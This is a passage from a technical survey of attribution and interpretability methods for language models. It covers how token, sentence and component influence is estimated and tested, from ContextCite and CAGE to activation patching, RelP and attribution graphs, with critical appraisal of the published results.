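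Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities do. Suppose an answer's log-odds are −4 when two key sentences are missing, and the first sentence adds 4 and the second adds 3. The answer's probability is then 0.02 with neither sentence, 0.50 with only the first, 0.27 with only the second, and 0.95 with both. Adding the separate effects on the probability would predict only 0.75 with both.

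In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. This is reasonable if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often true when Llama 3 8B answered questions or summarised news.

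Random deletion also helps with repeated evidence. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds are 3 if at least one is present and −3 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. A linear model fitted to all four combinations gives each a weight of 3, although it predicts 4.5 instead of 3 when both are present.

A sentence in the context can lead a model to generate a statement that the sentence doesn't support. If the model misstates a date from the context, ContextCite should identify the sentence with the date, whereas a search for supporting evidence would find nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the first kind of attribution contributive and the second corroborative.

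The ContextCite paper tested the method on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of question answering and one of news articles. It compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights and gradient lengths, and concluded that ContextCite was effective at finding the responsible sentences. One of the two measures was how well the summed scores predict the effect of new random deletions. ContextCite has an advantage on this measure because it is fitted to predict that effect, while the other methods were designed for something else.

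When ContextCite explains a single statement in the middle of an answer, it holds the earlier part of the answer fixed. It therefore misses any effect the prompt had on the statement through that earlier text, as with the repeated letter A in the previous section.

### Tracing influence through the answer

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover this indirect influence. Their method, CAGE, starts from the full table of scores that any step-by-step method produces. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum, so that the shares for each generated token add up to 1. It then reassigns any share held by an earlier generated token to the prompt tokens that influenced that token.

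Take a prompt with tokens A and B, and two generated tokens:

| | A | B | First generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Second generated token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Second token, traced to the prompt | 0.74 | 0.26 | – |

The 0.74 is the direct share of 0.1 plus the share that passes through the first generated token, 0.8 × 0.8. The 0.26 is calculated the same way, as 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2. Counting only the direct scores would make A and B look equally important for the second token.

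For longer texts, the paper puts the shares in a matrix A and computes

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

A² covers routes through one intermediate token, A³ covers routes through two, and so on. (The paper also gives a sum for a single token that, read literally, stops at one intermediate token, but the prompt shares add up to 1 only with the full series.) To explain several tokens together, CAGE adds their rows.

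This calculation assumes that whatever caused a token to be written also explains its later effects. Suppose a prompt asks for a French translation of "black", and the model writes "noir". The request for French determines the word's language, and "black" determines its meaning. If a later word depends only on the text being in French, CAGE still passes part of its score to "black".

CAGE also assumes that every influence originates in the prompt. A model solving a problem might pick x = 7 arbitrarily, or use a formula learned in training. The shares for that step must still add up to 1, so the prompt gets all the credit and none goes to chance or training.

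These assumptions matter most in long written reasoning, where nearly all the influence may pass through earlier text. Suppose the earlier tokens trace back to A and B at 0.74 and 0.26 on average, and a new token takes 90% of its score from them and 10% directly from B. Its traced shares are 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B, so A gets the larger share even though B is the only part of the prompt the token drew on directly. Late tokens would then tend to have similar maps regardless of their content, much as positive-only LRP maps converge after many layers.

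Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that negative scores can hold useful information, but discard them because their signs flip and their values explode when they pass through the graph. They present the graph as a simplified model of influence, not a description of the network's computation. Their test of the normalisation had mixed results. On 100 questions with Qwen 3 8B, removing it made deletion results worse when the scores came from deleting sentences (from 0.186 to 0.212, where lower is better), but slightly better when they came from attention times IG (from 0.351 to 0.346).

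The main tests compared CAGE with plain sums of direct scores, using five attribution methods, four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and three datasets. Each test deleted the highest-scored prompt sentences and measured the probability of the original output. CAGE did better than the plain sums in all 120 comparisons, by 11% on average for two of the datasets and 16% for the third, a set of arithmetic problems. This is good evidence that indirect influence is worth including, but it doesn't show that the tracing is right in detail, because the model didn't rewrite its reasoning after the prompt changed.

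The paper's headline gain of 40% is on another measure, coverage. This is the fraction of necessary sentences in an arithmetic problem that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share. Walker and Ewetz inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences. With one such distractor per real sentence, a map that gave every sentence the same score would achieve perfect coverage. The measure therefore favours evenly spread maps, and tracing scores through many steps tends to spread the scores out.

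### Attention and second derivatives

Other methods replace the scores for a single step. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduced in the same paper as their timings, resembles Grad-CAM. In each chosen layer, attention adds up value vectors vᵢ with weights λᵢ. Grad-ELLM takes the gradient w of the next token's logit with respect to that sum and gives position i the score

Hᵢ = ReLU(λᵢ · (w · vᵢ))

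It then adds up the scores across layers. This takes 0.32 seconds per review on Llama 3.1 8B, about half as long as gradient×input. However, like attention weights, these scores don't account for how earlier layers mix tokens.

Softmax often concentrates the weights on one token, so Grad-ELLM replaces them with the underlying query–key products, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For products of 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while the rescaled weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. The map becomes smoother, but it no longer divides up the sum the model computed.

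Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, multiply attention by two other quantities:

score of token i = Mᵢ · (½Sᵢ + ½Iᵢ)

- Mᵢ is the token's share of attention rollout towards the predicted token, weighted by the size of its value vectors.
- Sᵢ measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding moves.
- Iᵢ is the change in the whole distribution over next tokens when the token is masked. HETA measures it by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

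Measuring curvature requires second derivatives. The full matrix of these derivatives, the Hessian, is far too large to compute, so HETA multiplies it by random vectors of +1s and −1s and averages the size of the results.

Pramanik and colleagues argue that second derivatives reveal influence where the gradient is close to zero, using log(1 + eᶻ) at very negative z as an example. But at z = −10 the first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045, so the second derivative misses the influence too. The masking term would detect it because it measures the effect of actually changing the input.

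The formula for Sᵢ also uses only each token's own block of the Hessian. For f = x₁x₂, where each x stands for one token, this block is zero for both tokens, although the output comes entirely from their interaction. Because HETA multiplies by Mᵢ, a token with little attention gets a low score even if masking it changes the output completely.

HETA computes second derivatives and also runs the model once more for every token it masks. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Pramanik and colleagues computed the second derivatives in only the last six layers. They list running time and memory among HETA's limitations.

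### Explaining the whole distribution

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, change the target score instead. Just before the model computes its logits, it has a single vector y at the last position. The Jacobian Jₜ records how each number in y responds to each number in the embedding of token t. Choosing a direction v picks out one aspect of the prediction, and the token's score is the length of vᵀJₜ. One backward pass gives the scores of all the tokens. There are three versions:

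- Semantic Scope uses the output vector of a chosen token. This is the length of the ordinary logit gradient under another name.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself and so measures what makes y longer. Doubling the length turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0, which raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the whole distribution most.

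Fisher Scope is easiest to understand when only two tokens are likely. The direction is then the difference between their output vectors, and the score is proportional to the length of the gradient of their logit difference. The result is a contrastive explanation whose foil is the model's second most likely token. When many tokens are likely, as in a free translation, the method does not require choosing one of them.

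Temperature Scope seems harder to justify for ordinary text. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that Liu and colleagues used, a normalisation layer fixes the length of y, apart from learned scaling factors, so this length can account for only part of the model's confidence.

They tested the three versions on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The test data were 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where the last word depends on distant context, and 1,000 from a collection of German–English translations. They replaced the highest-scored 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. The best of the three versions significantly beat the better of IG and gradient×input in 10 of 12 cases.

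The margins were often small. On LAMBADA, where more negative is better, the scores were −1.32 against −1.28 for Llama 3.2 1B and −1.86 against −1.72 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. IG did better in one case, translation with Gemma 3 4B, at −1.34 against −1.20. Liu and colleagues picked the best of three versions in each case after seeing the results, which slightly favours their method, and they did not compare against any LRP method. More interestingly, Fisher and Temperature Scope did so well without using the target token, although the test measured that token's probability.

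### Deleting words

All these deletion results share the problem of unnatural inputs with the tests on images, and it may be worse for text, because removing a verb breaks the grammar. Researchers have tried several replacements:

| Study | What happens to the deleted text |
|---|---|
| ContextCite | whole sentences disappear |
| CAGE | tokens that mark the end of a text replace a sentence |
| Jacobian Scopes | zeros replace the embedding |
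| Grad-ELLM | zeros replace the embedding at random, depending on the score |

Deleting whole sentences keeps the rest grammatical, though a later "she" may lose its referent. It also gives no information about individual words.

The random version, called soft deletion, dates from 2023, and ReAGent later adapted it to generated text. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1. A retention score measures how close the model's output stays to the original. It is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if the output changes as much as it does when every embedding is zero. A removal score measures how far the output moves when each token is instead dropped with that probability.

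Huang and Chan noticed that a method can do well on these measures simply by giving high scores to many tokens. They demonstrated it with film reviews on Llama:

| Method | Words kept, on average | Retention score |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat every older method in this comparison because they kept four times as many words or more.

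Huang and Chan's correction raises all the scores in a map to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed number π. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Without the correction, the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second 1.07. With π = 0.5, the first set stays as it is, and α = ½ turns the second set into the first. The two methods then get the same result, as they should, since the second set of scores is the square of the first. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

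They ran the corrected test on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three classification and two generation datasets. On the retention score, every method beat random scores on average, but none was clearly best. On the removal score, Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, 0.919 against 0.887 for DeepLIFT on one and 0.520 against 0.517 on the other.

The larger of these leads depends on one dataset of yes/no questions, where removal scores were above 1.5 for every method. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM's average on that model falls to 0.55, behind value zeroing and plain attention at 0.57. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset, using the measure they reported.

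Worryingly, random scores matched or beat several methods on the removal score. They averaged 0.779 on one model, ahead of attention, value zeroing and ReAGent, and tied with IG at 0.499 on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context to do the task or the methods rank the top words wrongly.

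The correction also matters for HETA, which Pramanik and colleagues compared with nine other methods using the uncorrected scores. On a test of long-range word relations, HETA's removal score was 10.3 on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, while the next best method scored 2.05. On Llama 3.1 70B, the scores were 9.9 and 1.55. These leads may be real, but without each method's average attribution score, we can't tell how much of them comes from the amount of text deleted.

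### Planted evidence

Another kind of test adds known text to the prompt so that the correct attribution is known in advance. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 passages, each joining part of a story to a science text that answers a question. Their alignment measure is the attribution on the science text minus the attribution on the story, after scaling the total to 1.

HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, and ReAGent came second with 3.35 to 3.78. Under the stated definition, a method that assigns only positive scores cannot exceed 1, so the published numbers must be on some other scale. The labels for the relevant words came from two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, although the results table describes them as human.

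Such a test also assumes that the model ignored the story. A model might well have known that photosynthesis takes place in leaves without reading either text. Planting a cause avoids this problem better than planting a distraction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did something close to this with poisoning attacks, in which someone hides text in a document to control the model's answer. If the answer changes when the hidden text is present, that text had an effect, and a faithful method should find it. They report that ContextCite did so consistently. The planted-shortcut tests on image classifiers worked the same way and have the same limitation, since a planted cause is stronger and simpler than most of what shapes an ordinary answer.

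The studies also disagree about the older methods. ReAGent was second in HETA's alignment test but had the lowest retention score of any real method in Huang and Chan's corrected test, which shortened its search to save time. Huang and Chan also deleted whole words from film reviews in order of their scores. On Llama, value zeroing did best (0.262, higher is better), while IG (0.169) did slightly worse than a random order (0.177). Using the same passages and procedure for both models, Liu and colleagues found that IG nearly tied with gradient×input on Qwen2.5 1.5B but was much closer to random on Gemma 3 1B.

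Methods can also disagree about a single sentence. In a review containing the phrase "very little positive", Grad-ELLM marked the whole phrase, while other methods tended to mark "positive" or words near it. Grad-ELLM's map is easier to make sense of, which makes it more plausible but doesn't show that it is more faithful to the model's computation.

Every method in this section did best, or close to it, in tests run by its developers. The tests differed in which models they used, how they deleted text and which other methods they included, so their results can't be combined into one ranking.

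### Detecting unsupported answers

If attribution scores reflect what a model used, they should help detect answers that aren't supported by the documents it was given. Hu, He and colleagues (2024) tried this in *LRP4RAG* for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first finds relevant documents and the model then answers from them. They computed LRP scores from each answer back to the documents, using the same softmax rule as AttnLRP. Answers with hallucinations had lower relevance to the documents on average. The tests on Tower found a similar pattern for hallucinated translations.

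A threshold on average relevance was not enough to detect hallucinated answers reliably. It reached about 60% accuracy on answers from Llama 7B, 52% of which were hallucinated. On answers from Llama 13B, the best threshold reached 59.4%, no better than calling every answer normal.

Hu and colleagues then built two stronger detectors. The first is an ordinary classifier trained on the pattern of relevance scores. The second keeps the 20% of sentences with the highest relevance and separately prompts a language model to pick the sentences that matter most. The model then checks whether the two selections agree with each other and with the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Humans labelled the Llama answers, and GPT-4 labelled the Qwen answers.

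| Detector | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 51.6 | 59.7 | 63.3 | – |
| Fine-tuned language model | 61.6 | 64.9 | – | – |
| Probe on hidden states | – | – | 73.1 | 71.1 |
| LRP scores, best classifier | 69.2 | 69.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| LRP and language model checks | 73.4 | 71.7 | 77.2 | 76.2 |

On the Qwen answers, LRP scores alone were barely more useful than always answering "normal". The probe, which needs no attribution, was 7 to 9 percentage points better.

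The combined detector was the most accurate on all four sets, but it is unclear how much LRP contributes. On Qwen2.5 3B, removing the comparison between the two selections lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 73.8%, and removing the comparison between the LRP selection and the answer lowered it to 71.5%. The largest drop, to 70.2%, came from removing the one check that doesn't use LRP. Hu and colleagues did not try the same procedure with sentences chosen by a simpler method, such as attention or word overlap. They also reported results for the share of sentences that worked best on this dataset, 20%. Keeping 5% gave an accuracy of only 66.75%.

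The combined detector took 21 seconds per answer. The LRP pass alone took 0.131 seconds per token, about three times as long as generating the token.

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses relevance to prevent errors instead of detecting them. Its method, LIME (unrelated to the older attribution method of that name), works on models that answer questions about images or sound. Before generating each token, it computes AttnLRP scores and adjusts the model's keys and values so that more of the relevance falls on the image, with a penalty for changing the prediction too much. It discards these adjustments before starting on the next token.

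This raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9% on questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The best of five rival methods, none of which uses LRP, reached 87.0%. In a captioning test, the share of captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image fell from 52% to 42.7%. The share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%, while the two closest rivals raised it to about 80%. Some of the improvement in captions may therefore come from mentioning fewer objects.

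## 2022–2026: From input tokens to components inside the model

Scores for input tokens can't show where a calculation inside the model went wrong, so researchers have applied the same formulas to parts of the model, such as attention heads and neurons (individual numbers inside a feed-forward network). The resulting scores are easier to check than token scores, because a researcher can change one part, rerun the later layers and see how the output changes.

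### Replacing one value at a time

This check, activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example for GPT-2 small, an early language model. The original prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In the contrasting prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The target score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

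A program stores every internal value, or activation, from the original prompt. It then runs the model on the contrasting prompt, overwrites one activation with its stored value and records the change in the target score. Nanda overwrote the whole vector at each position and layer in turn. In the early layers, only the vector at the name after the comma, the one place where the two prompts differ, affected the score. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moved to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

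The direction of the replacement affects the result. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary". Restoring either one in the contrasting run recovers the answer, so both look important, but damaging only one in the original run changes nothing, so both look unimportant. The same problem arises when leave-one-out removes one of a car's two headlights. If the answer needs both heads, restoring only one doesn't recover it, while damaging either one loses it.

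The choice of target score matters here too. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold, and log-probabilities can't control for a patch that raises both the right and the wrong answer. The difference between two logits avoids both problems. Yin and Neubig used the same score for contrastive maps.

### Gradient times difference

Every patch takes a separate run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Nanda began at Anthropic, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

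effect of replacing a with a′ ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here M is the target score, a is an activation in the run that receives the patch, and a′ is its value on the other prompt. Nanda estimates that testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL is about 30,000 times faster this way than with real patching.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that a close variant of this formula is essentially gradient×input with a baseline, except that *a* is an internal activation instead of an input embedding.

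The contrasting prompt provides the baseline that attribution methods had lacked for text. It is a real sentence, unlike an all-zero embedding or a row of padding tokens, and running the model on it gives a baseline value for every head and neuron. It also makes explicit that the attribution should explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John".

As with the black parts of the killer whale, anything that has the same value in both prompts gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. Both of Nanda's prompts call for a name, so comparing them doesn't show how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next. Nanda regards this as part of the design, since it isolates one mechanism from the many others at work in the same sentence.

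The saturation problem also recurred. In the earlier example, f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), suppose a is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. The estimated effect of changing a from 2 to 0 is zero, although the output falls by 1. For the change from 0 to 2, the estimate is 2, but the output rises by only 1.

In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for attention heads but poor for the first feed-forward layer and for the residual stream, which is the whole vector that the layers update at each position. Nanda attributes the poor estimates to the method's linear approximation, which suits small changes, whereas replacing an entire vector is a large change. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and real patching to check them.

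### Components the gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two common reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components. Their method, AtP*, corrects for both.

The first cause is saturated attention. Suppose an attention head's query scores 8 with one key and 0 with another, so the first token gets 0.9997 of the weight. With the first key from the contrasting prompt, the score of 8 would drop to 0 and the weight would fall to 0.5. The slope of the softmax at 8 is so small that the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003. AtP* recomputes the softmax with the replaced key or query, gets the correct fall of 0.5, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

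The second cause is cancellation. A component may affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a tenth changes the total to 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves only the direct effect of 1.

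Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the runs needed to find and confirm the components with the largest real effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random groups of components, and AtP* did even better. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated texts.

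They evaluated the ranking of components, not the size of the estimates, because they assumed that a researcher would then actually patch the top components. Ruling out a false alarm this way takes only one extra run, but a component missed by the ranking never gets checked. They also provided a statistical test that patches random subsets of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

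### Averaging between two prompts

Information travels between components along specific connections, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores a connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Researchers use these scores to find a circuit, a small set of connections that reproduces a behaviour on its own. To test one, they give every connection outside the circuit its activation from the contrasting prompt and compute

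faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the target score with only the circuit intact, and b and b′ are the full model's scores on the original and contrasting prompts. If b is 3, b′ is −3 and m is 2, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.83.

To deal with saturation, Hanna and colleagues averaged gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does. Their method, EAP-IG, uses five points on the straight line between the embeddings of the two prompts. The points in between still don't correspond to real text, but only the embeddings of tokens that differ between the prompts change along the line. The path runs through the input embeddings, but the average gradient is multiplied by the change in a component deeper in the model. The score is therefore not exactly that component's integrated gradient, and completeness is not guaranteed.

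On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. The gap was largest for subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. This task needs the connection from the embeddings to the first feed-forward network, which the other methods scored highly but EAP did not. On the task with John and Mary, circuits from real patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6.

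EAP-IG scores correlated with the results of real patching at above 0.8 on every task, always more strongly than EAP scores did. But their errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and their ranking of all the connections matched the real ranking less well than EAP's did. EAP-IG's advantage was in roughly the top 50 connections, which matter most for a small circuit.

### Relevance patching

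*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) kept the difference in activations between the two prompts but replaced the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). RelP multiplies this coefficient by a′ − a, whereas LRP calculates a component's relevance by multiplying the coefficient by the component's activation.

An example shows why this helps with whole vectors. Suppose a normalisation layer divides a vector by its length, and the target score is the first number of the output. The vector is (1, 0) on one prompt and (0, 1) on the other, so replacing the first with the second changes the score by −1. The gradient at (1, 0) is (0, 0), because lengthening the vector doesn't change the output and a tiny sideways step barely changes its first number. Attribution patching therefore estimates an effect of zero. Holding the divisor at 1, as Ali and colleagues'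 rule does, gives a coefficient of (1, 0) and the correct estimate of −1. Nanda had suggested the same fix without referring to LRP.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. The table gives each estimate's correlation with real patching for four of their eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

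| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP did better in almost every case, with about the same amount of computation. In these tests it did not use the LRP rule that holds attention weights constant, so the gain comes from the rules for normalisation, activation functions and, in Gemma and Qwen, gated products. The weak results on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are a reason for caution about larger models.

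### Measuring the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the error of attribution patching with second derivatives. For a change δ = a′ − a, it is

error = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the target score. If M = a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The gradient gives 4 and the second-order term supplies the other 4. Dividing the second term by the first gives a reliability score, here 1, and a score near or above 1 is a warning that the estimate may be badly wrong.

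They argue that most of the error arises further downstream, not in the nonlinearity right next to the component. For neurons, the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This need not contradict AtP*, whose main correction concerns queries and keys, where a saturated softmax comes immediately after the component.

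A single second-order step only raises the predicted fall for the saturated head above from 0.003 to 0.013, when the true fall is 0.5. The reliability score of 4 does flag the problem, though. For such large changes, Zhang and Wang split the move into several steps. With five steps, the correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on that model.

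Learning the errors from a few real patches takes less compute. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt many components' errors have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same time to patch the highest-scored components. Errors also recur across prompts, and corrections learned on earlier prompts removed 75 to 79% of the error in estimates of average effects over many factual prompts.

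### Benchmark results

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, scores circuits of many sizes by how much of the model's performance they retain. The table averages its published ratios over 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | Replacement activations | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | dataset average | 0.47 |
| EAP | contrasting prompt | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, path through activations | contrasting prompt | 1.30 |
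| EAP-IG, path through inputs | contrasting prompt | 1.56 |

EAP-IG with a path through the inputs beat EAP in all 11 combinations. A ratio above 1 means the circuit outperformed the full model, which can happen when the circuit leaves out components that lower the target score. A high ratio is therefore good evidence that the method finds helpful components, but not that it finds all the important ones. Hanna and colleagues raised the same concern about one of their own best circuits.

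Arora, Wu and colleagues later found that RelP was the best attribution method on this benchmark (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their other experiments.

These rankings depend on the test. Replacing activations with their averages, instead of with those from the contrasting prompt, halves EAP's overall score but raises its score in two of the 11 combinations. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding circuits, warns that the choice of replacement can reverse the order of the methods. Gradient-based scores also vary widely from one input to another, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes.

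### Dependence on the contrasting prompt

Even a well-chosen pair of prompts gives a narrow result. Nanda's two prompts introduce John and Mary in the same order, so they can't separate the heads in GPT-2 that track a name's position from those that track the name itself. A pair that also swaps the first two names could separate them. A circuit found with either pair may also behave differently on other kinds of text, so Nanda treats such results as a first step towards a general account of a component.

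Many behaviours have no obvious contrasting prompt. Arora and colleagues tried a baseline of zero for each neuron instead, and their main findings held. Zero is easier to defend for a neuron than for an embedding, because a neuron at zero passes nothing on. But setting many neurons to zero at once can still put the model in a state it never reaches on real text, so Arora and colleagues replaced the excluded neurons with average activations in their main evaluation.

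The target propagation method of Jantsch and colleagues also needs no contrasting prompt, and it can score heads and neurons in the same backward pass as tokens. *Beyond Patching* (2026) collects gradients from many prompts for one task and looks for shared directions. On GPT-2 small, this roughly matched EAP and its variants, and it beat them on four of the six tasks shown when only the top ten heads counted. Both methods remove the need to write a second prompt but lose the control that a matched pair provides.

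### Attribution graphs

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace a prediction through connected internal features. These features come from a separate neural network, called a transcoder, which is trained to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers hope that a single feature is easier to interpret than a single neuron.

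Attention and normalisation still lie between one feature and the next, so the method fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for the current prompt. The input to each feature is then a weighted sum of earlier features' activations, plus terms for the token embeddings, biases and the transcoder's errors. If two earlier features have activations of 2 and 3 and the fixed weights are 1.5 and −0.5, their links score 3 and −1.5. This step adds no approximation, because gradient×input is exact for a linear function.

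The LRP rules of Ali and colleagues hold exactly these two quantities constant. Arora and colleagues cite both lines of work as precedents for their version of RelP, which they developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues developed theirs.

| Part of the model | RelP (Arora and colleagues) | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | constant | constant |
| Normalisation divisor | constant | constant |
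| Feed-forward network | model's own neurons, with LRP rules | learned features in its place |

Despite their similarities, LRP and attribution graphs treat the feed-forward network differently. LRP changes only the backward pass, not the model's computation. An attribution graph describes a model in which transcoders replace the feed-forward networks, with an error term for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. AttnLRP is less similar to either method because it sends half of the relevance through the attention weights.

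Like the rules of Ali and colleagues, attribution graphs therefore don't show why a head attended to a token. In the John and Mary example, heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small move the information that "John" occurred twice to the last position. Later heads use it in their queries, attend to the other name and copy it. With the attention weights held constant, the score can show that a later head copied "Mary", but it leaves out the earlier heads' influence on where that head attended. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues let gradients pass through the attention weights when they tested such prompts, so their high correlations don't show that freezing the weights would be harmless.

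### Neurons or learned features

The features may also not be the units that the model itself uses, since they are learned in separate training. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features. The part that this approximation misses, called the error term, can be important. In Pythia-70M, removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance on subject–verb agreement.

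The main argument for learned features has been that they give smaller circuits. In the same experiment, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas accounting for half took about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues trace much of this gap to where researchers had measured the neurons. Earlier comparisons measured the output of the feed-forward network, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring just before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, chosen by RelP scores, reproduced almost all of the agreement behaviour, and removing them destroyed almost all of it.

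This is a strong result for four simple sentence patterns, and it avoids the transcoder's errors. But it doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning. Kramár and colleagues, who also scored neurons, cite growing evidence that meaningful units are directions that combine many neurons.

### Looking for the cause of a behaviour

Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, repeated one of Anthropic's case studies on Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, without first naming the state. They used attribution to find small groups of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from the city to its state. Changing the activations of these neurons changed the model's answer. As with the source tag on the horse photographs, this intervention is better evidence than the attribution scores.

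Researchers have also applied these tools to behaviour they would like to remove. One of Hanna and colleagues' six tasks tested gender bias. GPT-2 tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she", and the contrasting prompt replaces "nurse" with "man". EAP-IG found circuits that reproduced more than 80% of the bias, although real patching did better for circuits of up to 500 connections. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses EAP-IG to search for the connections that make a language model overstate its confidence in its answers.

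A faithful circuit for such a behaviour shows where a repair might be made, but removing its connections could also damage correct behaviour. The connections that produce "she" after "nurse" may also produce it after "Mary", and a test that uses only professions would not detect this damage.
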